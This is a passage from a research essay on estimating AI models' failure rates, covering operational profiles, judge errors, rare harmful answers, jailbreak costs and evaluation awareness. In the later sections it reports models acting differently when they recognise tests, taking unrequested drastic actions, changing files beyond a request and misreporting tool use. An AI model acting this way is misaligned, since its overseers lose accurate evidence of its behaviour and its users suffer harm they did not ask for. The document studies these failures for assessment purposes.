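The choice between broad and narrow kinds should depend on where the model's failure rate changes. A broad kind can combine requests with different failure rates, such as invoices in neat and untidy handwriting, but a sample will contain few examples of each narrow kind and miss many altogether. Some tasks may have no good compromise. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two requests that any sensible list would treat as the same kind can therefore have very different chances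 of failure.

### Common tasks and rare demands

For common tasks, the available measurements are good enough to be useful. Correcting errors in software made up 6 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, or about 60,000 in a sample of a million. A provider could draw thousands of these at random, including their attachments and earlier messages, and test a new model on them. It could repeat this every month to keep up with changes in use. The provider would still have to combine each task's share of use with its test results to calculate a failure rate, but it would not need a complete list of the model's uses.

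This approach doesn't work for demands that are rare but could cause severe harm. Suppose that requests for help with a particular kind of attack rise from 1 to 10 in a million conversations. The shares of the broad categories would change by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, and a sample of a million would probably contain too few examples to pass Anthropic's privacy limits. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. At that volume, the same rise per million messages would mean 25,000 such requests a day instead of 2,500.

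The published samples can also leave out the conversations that matter most here. For its September 2025 chat figures, Anthropic used only conversations that its systems had not flagged as possible violations of its rules. That is reasonable for a study of the economy, but it underrepresents dangerous requests.

Anthropic's safety staff see more than the public does. When they use Clio to look for abuse, they switch off the minimum cluster sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, this exposed a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio could detect the network because it produced many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a pattern of behaviour is absent.

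## Estimating failure rates for neural networks and language models

Researchers combined operational profiles with test results for image classifiers before they did so for language models. An image classifier is a neural network that gives each picture a label such as "cat" or "red light".

### Image classifiers, cell by cell

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example, even when camera noise rather than an attacker produced it. An ordinary test set contains only one version of each picture, so it can miss these failures.

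Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore test a region around each picture. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. If a share Qᵢ of real inputs falls in cell i, and the classifier mislabels a fraction rᵢ of the inputs in that cell, then

**probability of misclassification = Σ Qᵢ · rᵢ**

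The sum is the same as for the invoice program, with cells in place of kinds of invoice. The method estimates Qᵢ by placing a small smooth hump over every recorded input and adding up the humps, so cells near many recorded inputs get more weight. It estimates rᵢ by running the classifier on random inputs drawn from the cell.

Nobody could label all those inputs by hand. Zhao and colleagues therefore make the cells smaller than the smallest distance between any two recorded inputs with different labels. All the inputs in a cell should then have the same true label, so one labelled picture can serve as the oracle for thousands of variations.

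The simplest example is classifying points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The other two rows of the table are for standard image datasets.

| Data | Errors on the ordinary test set | Average failure rate of the cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

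On the photographs, the estimated error rate is about 1 in 12 from the test set and nearly 1 in 4 from the cell method. The higher figure applies only if every variation inside a cell is equally likely in use, as the method assumes, and real changes in lighting or focus may not follow that pattern. A companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), argues that testers should concentrate on the adversarial examples that users are likely to meet, for the same reason that Adams's 5,000-year faults deserve little testing effort. It also warns that developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of picture for training, so the training data may be a poor guide to Q.

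For the points on the square, the weighted figure is less than a third of the test error. The two should roughly agree if the test points came from the same distribution as the points encountered in use. One possible reason for the gap is that when a cell contains no recorded point, the method treats the classifier's majority answer as the true label, so a cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong counts as having no errors.

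The method becomes hard to apply when each input consists of many numbers. A picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would create 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. Zhao and colleagues used a second neural network to compress each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph to 16, then tested only the cells that inputs were most likely to fall into during use. For the photographs, testing 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each took about 43 hours of computing.

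In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) reduced the work further by testing a random sample of cells. They also compared a normally trained classifier with one trained on adversarial examples. On the photographs, adversarial training raised the error rate on the ordinary test set from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent but lowered the failure rate estimated by the cell method. A buyer would therefore choose a different classifier depending on which measure they used.

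Text is even harder to divide into cells than images are, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a tiny change to one pixel doesn't change what a picture shows.

### From cells to kinds of task

HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum but replaces cells with broad task domains, such as coding and reasoning. It divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. An operational profile supplies the weights at both levels. The result is the chance that the language model will complete the next N tasks without a failure. If the success rate is known to be 90 per cent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

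In practice, the success rate is uncertain, so HIP-LLM accepts a set of starting beliefs about it and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. Take a simplified example with one kind of task. The assessor treats past experience as equivalent to ten tests, of which the model would have passed between five and nine. Let a be the number of passes and b the number of failures, counting both the imagined tests and the real ones. The chance that the next N tasks all succeed is

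**a/(a + b) · (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) · … · (a + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)**

Each factor is the chance that the model passes one more task, given that it has passed all those before it. If the model passes 90 per cent of its real tests, the chance of ten successes in a row is as follows.

| Starting belief | After 50 real tests | After 500 real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes in ten | 18% | 32% |
| Nine passes in ten | 38% | 35% |

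With 50 tests, the answer depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand. With 500, it hardly does.

HIP-LLM also lets subdomains of the same domain share evidence. Good results in basic Python raise the reliability estimate for data science, especially if the model has had few data-science tests. Separate domains share no evidence, on the grounds that failures on coding tasks reveal little about failures on legal tasks. Assessors who doubt this can put coding and law under one larger domain.

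Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this method on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on yes-or-no questions and 55.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions from school exams, the two reading scores mentioned earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent. The researchers then changed only the assumed mix of the two kinds of question. The table gives the weighted average of each model's scores and the chance of ten successes in a row at that average.

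| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o: average | GPT-4o: ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5: average | Sonnet 4.5: ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models look similar when the profile contains few exam questions, but Sonnet 4.5 is almost 40 times as likely to complete ten tasks when the profile contains many. An assessor can therefore worry less about the profile when a model performs about equally well on everything in it.

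These profiles are illustrations, and none of them describes what any group of users asks. The middle one weights the two test sets by their sizes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. Its exam score is also oddly low, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82 per cent on the same questions, and something about the run may have lowered it. Even if so, the method of calculating the overall failure rate from the mix is still valid.

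Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true success rate, 58.6 per cent. HIP-LLM and three simpler methods all came within 2 percentage points of it. Supplying the correct profile reduced the error in the smaller simulated test but not in the larger one. These results are weak evidence about the value of a correct profile, because the wrong profile happened to give almost the same average.

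### A claim about one service and its users

Zhao concludes that a reliability figure should be attached to one version of a service, used by a stated group of people, rather than to a model's name. Zhao's worked example is a customer-support model that reads a customer's account summary and the company's policies, answers billing questions and can recommend passing a case to staff, but cannot change an account.

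The company will accept the service only if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing-dispute conversations contain a serious failure. Each part of that claim needs a definition:

- One demand is a whole conversation, from the customer's first message about a dispute until the customer gets an adequate answer, the model passes the case to staff, the customer gives up or the conversation reaches its length limit.
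- Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is settled.
- The version covers the model, its standing instructions, the documents it can retrieve, its filters and permissions, and the rules for routing requests.

In Zhao's invented result, the estimated failure rate is 1.8 per cent and the 95 per cent upper limit is 2.9 per cent. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. The estimate meets the target of 2.5 per cent but the upper limit does not, so the company should not accept the service yet. The result does not show that the true rate is above the target. If the proportion of failures stayed the same, about 1,400 conversations would bring the limit down to the target.

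That test is practical to run and needs far fewer cases than the millions required for an ultra-reliable system. But the result applies only to these customers and this version. Zhao proposes the scheme as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested all of it on a real service.

### Different wordings of the same request

Customers with the same dispute describe it differently. One types a short question, another pastes in the whole bill, and a third writes in a second language. A pocket calculator treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum because its designers made it ignore spaces, but nobody can build into a language model a similar guarantee that it will treat different descriptions of the same dispute alike.

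Zhao calls the chance of success across such variations *local probabilistic robustness*. Let K(z|d) be the share of people with demand d who express it as the input z, and let F(z) be the chance that the model fails on that input. Then

**probability of failure on demand d = Σ K(z|d) · F(z)**

Suppose 80 per cent of customers who dispute a late fee ask a short question, and the model fails on 1 per cent of these questions. The other 20 per cent paste in their bill, and the model fails on 11 per cent of these messages. The true failure rate for late-fee disputes is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11, or 3 per cent. A tester who tried only short questions would report 1 per cent.

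The cells used for image classifiers did a similar job. Each cell represented one demand, and small changes to pixels corresponded to different wordings. But sentences lack the natural measure of distance that pixels have. Software that compares texts can rate "Refund the fee" and "don't refund the fee" as very similar, so testers need another way to check that two wordings make the same request. They also need to know which wordings customers use. The experiment in which prompt formats moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points shows how large the effect can be, but not how often it causes a failure in use.

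A random sample of real conversations already contains different wordings in the right proportions, so testers should not count this variation a second time. Variation in wording causes the most trouble when people or models write the test questions and include only one tidy version of each.

### Mistakes by the judge

For many tasks, no simple check can decide whether an answer was a failure. Human experts disagree and are too slow to grade millions of answers, so testers often use a second language model as the oracle. According to Zhao, such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers that resemble their own. Zhao also cites a study by Lexin Zhou and colleagues in which human participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions. In the same study, newer models declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded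 plausible.

If the true failure rate is p, and the judge catches a share s of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good answers, then

**measured failure rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)**

Suppose the billing service fails in 1.8 per cent of conversations, and a judge catches 90 per cent of the failures (s) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good conversations (f). The measured rate is then 2.6 per cent, above the company's target. The assessor can calculate the true rate from the measured one only if s and f are known. If s is known but f could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.3 per cent, and judging another million conversations would not narrow that range.

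To estimate s and f, experts have to check some of the judge's decisions. A second model is less useful for this because it can share the judge's bias and make the same mistakes. Zhao recommends checking enough cases in each important group, because a judge that works well in English may do worse in another language. The judge also needs its own version number, because a stricter marking scheme would raise the measured failure rate even if the service hadn't changed.

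The measured success rate depends on how success is defined, even when the oracle is exact. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on programming tasks whose solutions software could check. It solved 47.1 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt and 49.4 per cent in at least one of three attempts. The first figure is the relevant one for a user who runs whatever the model writes, but a user who can test three programs and keep the best can use the second.

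### Dependence between answers

Ten turns of one conversation are not ten independent tests, because a model that misreads the bill in the second turn may repeat the error in every later answer. Separate conversations can also depend on each other, for example when a hundred customers ask about the same faulty invoice run or the service retrieves the same out-of-date policy for all of them.

Statisticians have a standard correction for groups of equal size. If testers have n answers in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group go together (0 for independent, 1 for identical), then

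**effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

With 2,000 answers from 200 ten-turn conversations and ρ at 0.3, the effective number of independent answers is about 540. An assessor who counted all 2,000 as independent would claim nearly twice the precision that the evidence supports. Treating each conversation as one demand, as in the billing claim, accounts for correlation within conversations but not between them.

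HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of the others. This assumption suits benchmark tests and single questions but excludes agents with memory, because what an agent stores or changes during one task can affect its performance on the next.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to find out how much memory of earlier questions matters by giving a model 299 reading questions in a single session, which had accumulated about 200 kilobytes of conversation by the end. They then represented the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate from 91.5 per cent to 94 and 94.5 per cent, and found that HIP-LLM's results shifted smoothly. But this tests only a change in the average success rate, and does not test the clustering of failures, which is the most damaging effect of dependence.

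Zhao leaves a full method for agents to later research. The natural demand for an agent is the whole task from start to finish. The judge has to examine what the agent did along the way, because an agent might return a correct report after deleting files it had no permission to touch.

### Measuring very rare answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse the same request a thousand times and then give a dangerous answer. A tester who makes such a request only once will nearly always see a refusal.

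In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. They first took each model's most predictable answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers for each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one predictable answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
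| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model judged the answers, and even rare errors matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false alarm rate was much lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the requests counted in the last column could still be false alarms.

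Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling, used earlier to oversample rare demands, can also oversample rare answers, and Angell and colleagues use it to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. On their tests, this matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

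The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor could not apply it to a closed model without the developer's help. It can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives. Finally, it measures one request at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

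### Forecasting from a small sample to a large one

A developer may test a thousand requests before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest requests in a small sample to forecast how risky the worst request in a much larger sample will be.

For each request, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even if none of a thousand requests has produced a dangerous answer, some will have come closer than others. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in n exceeds. Results from the statistics of extreme values suggest that, for large n,

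**−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−c)**

where C and c are constants. On suitable scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and then extend. In the invented example below, the developer has measured the first two rows. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a quarter less, so the forecast takes off another quarter with every tenfold increase in requests.

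| Riskiest 1 request in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The chance that at least one of n requests produces the behaviour is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that request i produces it. This chance can be high even if each request carries little risk. For example, a million requests that each carry a 1 in a million risk have a 63 per cent chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

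Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. Forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample rather than only its extreme end. The misses could be very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

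Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out all other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would produce an answer containing the keyword more than half the time. The method also did fairly well at forecasting how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions, though these choices may not match what the model does in open-ended work.

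The largest forecast by Jones and colleagues covered three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would cover six, and they could not check the line that far out. They expect it to hold, but in one application their forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as the forecasts got longer.

The forecast assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. Suppose 1 real request in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that always produces the dangerous answer. A sample of 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including one. If the sample includes none, the ten highest probabilities all come from ordinary requests, and a line through them doesn't account for the unusual kind, although a million real requests would include about ten of them. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use and updating the forecast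 while the model is in service. They acknowledge that this may not be enough against attackers, who can change their requests after seeing how the model responds.

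## When use depends on the system being tested

Attackers who change their requests after seeing a model's answers break an assumption behind most of the calculations so far. Using the formula pfd = Σ Q(x) · F(x) means assuming that the system does not influence Q, the pattern of use, and that F, which marks the failures, is the same in a test as in use. Both assumptions are reasonable for a reactor's shutdown software, since better software does not make a coolant pipe more likely to break. But people give harder work to a better general-purpose AI model, attackers look for requests on which it fails, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

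### Better models get harder work

Suppose a programming model fails on 2 per cent of routine tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, and a tenth of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 4.8 per cent. Its successor halves both rates, so a test on the old mix of tasks gives 2.4 per cent. If users respond by raising the share of hard tasks to 40 per cent, the new model will fail on 6.6 per cent of its work, a higher rate than the old model's even though it does better on both kinds of task.

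Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this kind of feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank charges high interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The researchers replace the fixed distribution of use with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying model θ. Users experience the new model's performance on D(new), but testers can sample only from D(old) before release.

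If the developer doesn't change the new model and its use settles down, one more test on the new traffic corrects the error. When users also respond to the test results, the correction can take longer or never happen. For example, a provider might publish a model's failure rate every month, and users might then decide what share of the tasks they give it the next month will be hard. The model fails on 1 per cent of routine tasks and 21 per cent of hard ones. When the published rate is 5 per cent, users make a fifth of their tasks hard, so the next rate is also 5 per cent. For each percentage point the published rate is below 5 per cent, the share of hard tasks rises by 2.5 points in the first case below and 6 points in the second. The share falls by the same amounts for each point above 5 per cent.

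| Test | Published rate, mild response | Published rate, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Month 1 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Month 2 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Month 3 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Month 4 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Month 5 | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| Month 6 | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Every monthly figure is accurate for the month it measures. With the mild response, the gap from 5 per cent halves each month, so the rate settles there. With the strong response, each result leads to an overreaction, and the rate ends up alternating between 1 and 9.8 per cent for as long as the provider keeps publishing. The boundary between these outcomes is a response of 5 points, at which a one-point change in the published rate changes the next month's rate by one point.

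Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for retraining, in which a developer repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the last one produced. Let ε be the most that use can shift for a given change in the model. Let γ measure how sharply the training objective curves around its best point, and β how strongly its slope reacts to changes in the model or the data. Each round then changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before, so retraining is certain to settle if

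**ε < γ/β**

Above that limit it may never settle. In the published-rates example, γ/β is 1 if the provider chooses the figure that minimises squared error.

Large language models do not satisfy these conditions, because their training objectives lack the simple curved shape that the proof requires. Use may also change abruptly. People might give a model small pieces of a project until it can complete the whole thing, and then hand over whole projects. Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example of endless alternation involves this kind of abrupt change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) has the provider choose at random from a mixture of models, which can be stable however abruptly use responds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds such mixtures with far fewer releases. The guarantee covers the mixture as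 a whole, not each model in it.

A stable result can also be poor. In the example, the published rate settles at 5 per cent, well above the 3 per cent measured before release. The theory also assumes that the same model always attracts the same use, but people's habits drift even when the model stays the same.

### Attackers with a budget

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) concludes that security never has a fixed operational profile. Attackers give up on approaches that fail, learn from each other and invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. A log of last year's attacks can therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

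Their simplest example is an attacker who guesses passwords at random without repeating any. If there are 10,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 9,000 wrong guesses, the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance. An assessor who saw reactor software pass 9,000 tests would become more confident in it, but here 9,000 failed guesses make the next one more likely to succeed.

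A request that defeats a model's safeguards might be absent from a billion logged conversations. Someone who finds it can send it every day and pass it on to others. Security engineers therefore drop Q and ask about the worst demand available to the attacker:

**worst case = the largest F(x) among all demands x that the attacker could send**

A worst-case claim holds whatever the attacker chooses, but it must assume limits on what the attacker can do. For instance, cryptographers prove that nobody can break a protocol with less than a certain amount of computing power, provided some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that such proofs are about a model of the system, and that an attacker can succeed by violating one of the model's assumptions.

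No comparable proof exists for the safeguards of a large language model, and an attacker with unlimited effort could probably override them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found ways to override the safeguards across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested. The expert effort this took differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

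Effort can therefore take the place of time in a probabilistic claim. Littlewood and colleagues write E for the effort that the next breach will require, measured in money, hours, skill or some combination, and define

**R(e) = P(E > e)**

as the chance that the system withstands an attack costing e. If 20 independent teams each spend $10,000 without success, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of such teams would succeed on that budget. This is the usual calculation for failure-free tests, with teams instead of requests as the sample. It applies only to attackers who resemble the teams.

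It also covers one attacker at a time. If each of 1,000 independent attackers has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Once that person publishes the method, others can repeat the attack with hardly any effort.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of attacking AI models. FAR.AI found no general way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, but it got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. These estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and a more inventive attacker might pay less. They still clearly separate the models, which a failure rate on ordinary traffic could not do.

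*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use such measurements to estimate the harm from novices with less than $30,000. Hired testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. The developer then calculates the expected harm from these times and from experts' estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. The developer keeps testing after release so that it can tighten the safeguards before the estimate passes an agreed limit.

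The result is again a probability, but it depends on the number, persistence and skill of attackers, about whom there is little data. The argument also requires the model to behave in the evaluation as it would in deployment, which Clymer and colleagues list as a separate assumption.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can make a test misleading even if the test requests match real ones exactly. A model might misbehave on 1 per cent of the requests it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real requests as tests, the failure rate will be 0.1 per cent in testing and 0.95 per cent in use. Running more tests would make the 0.1 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

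The error comes from the difference between 90 and 5 per cent. A model equally suspicious in both settings would fail equally often in both. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes suspicion caused by a task from suspicion caused by an artificial setting. A strange but genuine task might make a model suspicious in use too, so a test that reproduces it can still be accurate, but an unconvincing imitation of a user's computer creates suspicion that would not arise in use.

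Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 by showing nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Both teams report the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1.

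| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues, best model, all transcripts | 0.83 |
| Needham and colleagues, best model, agents' work | 0.95 |
| Li and colleagues, lowest of 12 models | 0.76 |
| Li and colleagues, highest of 12 models | 0.89 |

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differ. In Li and colleagues' study, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. But writing style also affects the scores. In one of their experiments, all the models judged real conversations with Claude to be less test-like than those with other models, so the choice of conversations can change which model seems most aware.

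A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so these scores are closer to an upper limit. Counting how often models raise the subject unprompted gives a lower limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). In Souly and colleagues' simulated research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent.

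If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish tests from real use by examining models' internal activity, even though more than 93.9 per cent of the models' responses did not mention being tested.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of robot-control tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. An obvious hazard might make a model both more likely to suspect a test and more careful, so suspicion may not have caused the whole difference. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with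 test recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In one *SayDo* episode, the model noted in its reasoning that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the testers wanted the dangerous action and carried it out. A model may also take a risk because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. In simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. An assessor therefore can't correct a test result by assuming the true failure rate is always higher.

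### Making tests more realistic

Many safety tests use one model to play the user and imitate the files and tools that the tested model works with. The tested models are good at spotting this. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave each model pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The models picked the simulated one between 1 and 14 per cent of the time, depending on the model. If the transcripts were indistinguishable, they would have picked it half the time. The rate rose to between 6 and 26 per cent when the simulator wrote several versions of each step, revised them and kept the most convincing one.

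In the more realistic tests, GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. The cruder tests had therefore misrepresented which kinds of misbehaviour each model was likely to show, as well as how often.

Ordinary tasks are easier to imitate than dangerous ones. Souly and colleagues took real programming sessions from their own institute and simulated the same tasks. The best model identified the simulated session in only 62 per cent of pairs, and most did no better than chance. The models could still recognise tests that offered an opportunity for sabotage.

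In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real programming sessions partway through and had a model play the user and tools for up to three more exchanges. When a judge compared the results with other real sessions, it preferred the continued sessions 42 per cent of the time, the uncut originals 43 per cent and tests invented from scratch 29 per cent. Only five of 900 such tests of three models contained any sign of suspicion.

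These tests steer an agent into a chosen situation, such as one where the user only asks questions but the agent might change files anyway. The unwanted behaviour occurred in 1 to 94 per cent of tests, depending on the situation and the model. To turn those figures into a failure rate in use, an assessor would still need to know how often each situation arises.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI researchers proposed in December 2025 that developers take their test cases from past conversations, which supply both realistic requests and their frequencies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They chose users' messages at random, kept the conversation up to each one and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies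 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was their forecast. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations.

These replays are close to acceptance testing, whereas OpenAI's existing tests mostly reuse conversations in which earlier models did badly. OpenAI cautions that error rates on those hard cases do not represent average traffic. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the hard cases.

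The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

Replays solve much of the recognition problem. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The rate at which it labelled replayed conversations as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Some clues may remain, since Li and colleagues found that a conversation keeps traces of the model that first wrote it even after another model has rewritten its last nine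 messages.

Replays do not account for users adapting to a new model, because they test it on D(old). Williams and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by running GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 and on others they had held with GPT-5.4. The change in conversations would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can reduce. These results suggest that use changes only moderately between one release and a similar successor. Williams and colleagues warn that they do not show what would happen if a model gained markedly new abilities.

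A random sample of a million replays will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Outside researchers, who lack the private logs, can replay public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, whose chats date from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 with private logs to 2.44, which is still small enough for a rough check.

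Agents are much harder to replay than chats. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which can read or change files, websites and other programs. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impossible, and running an untested agent on the live versions could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. A second model was shown a real session and an imitated one and asked to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

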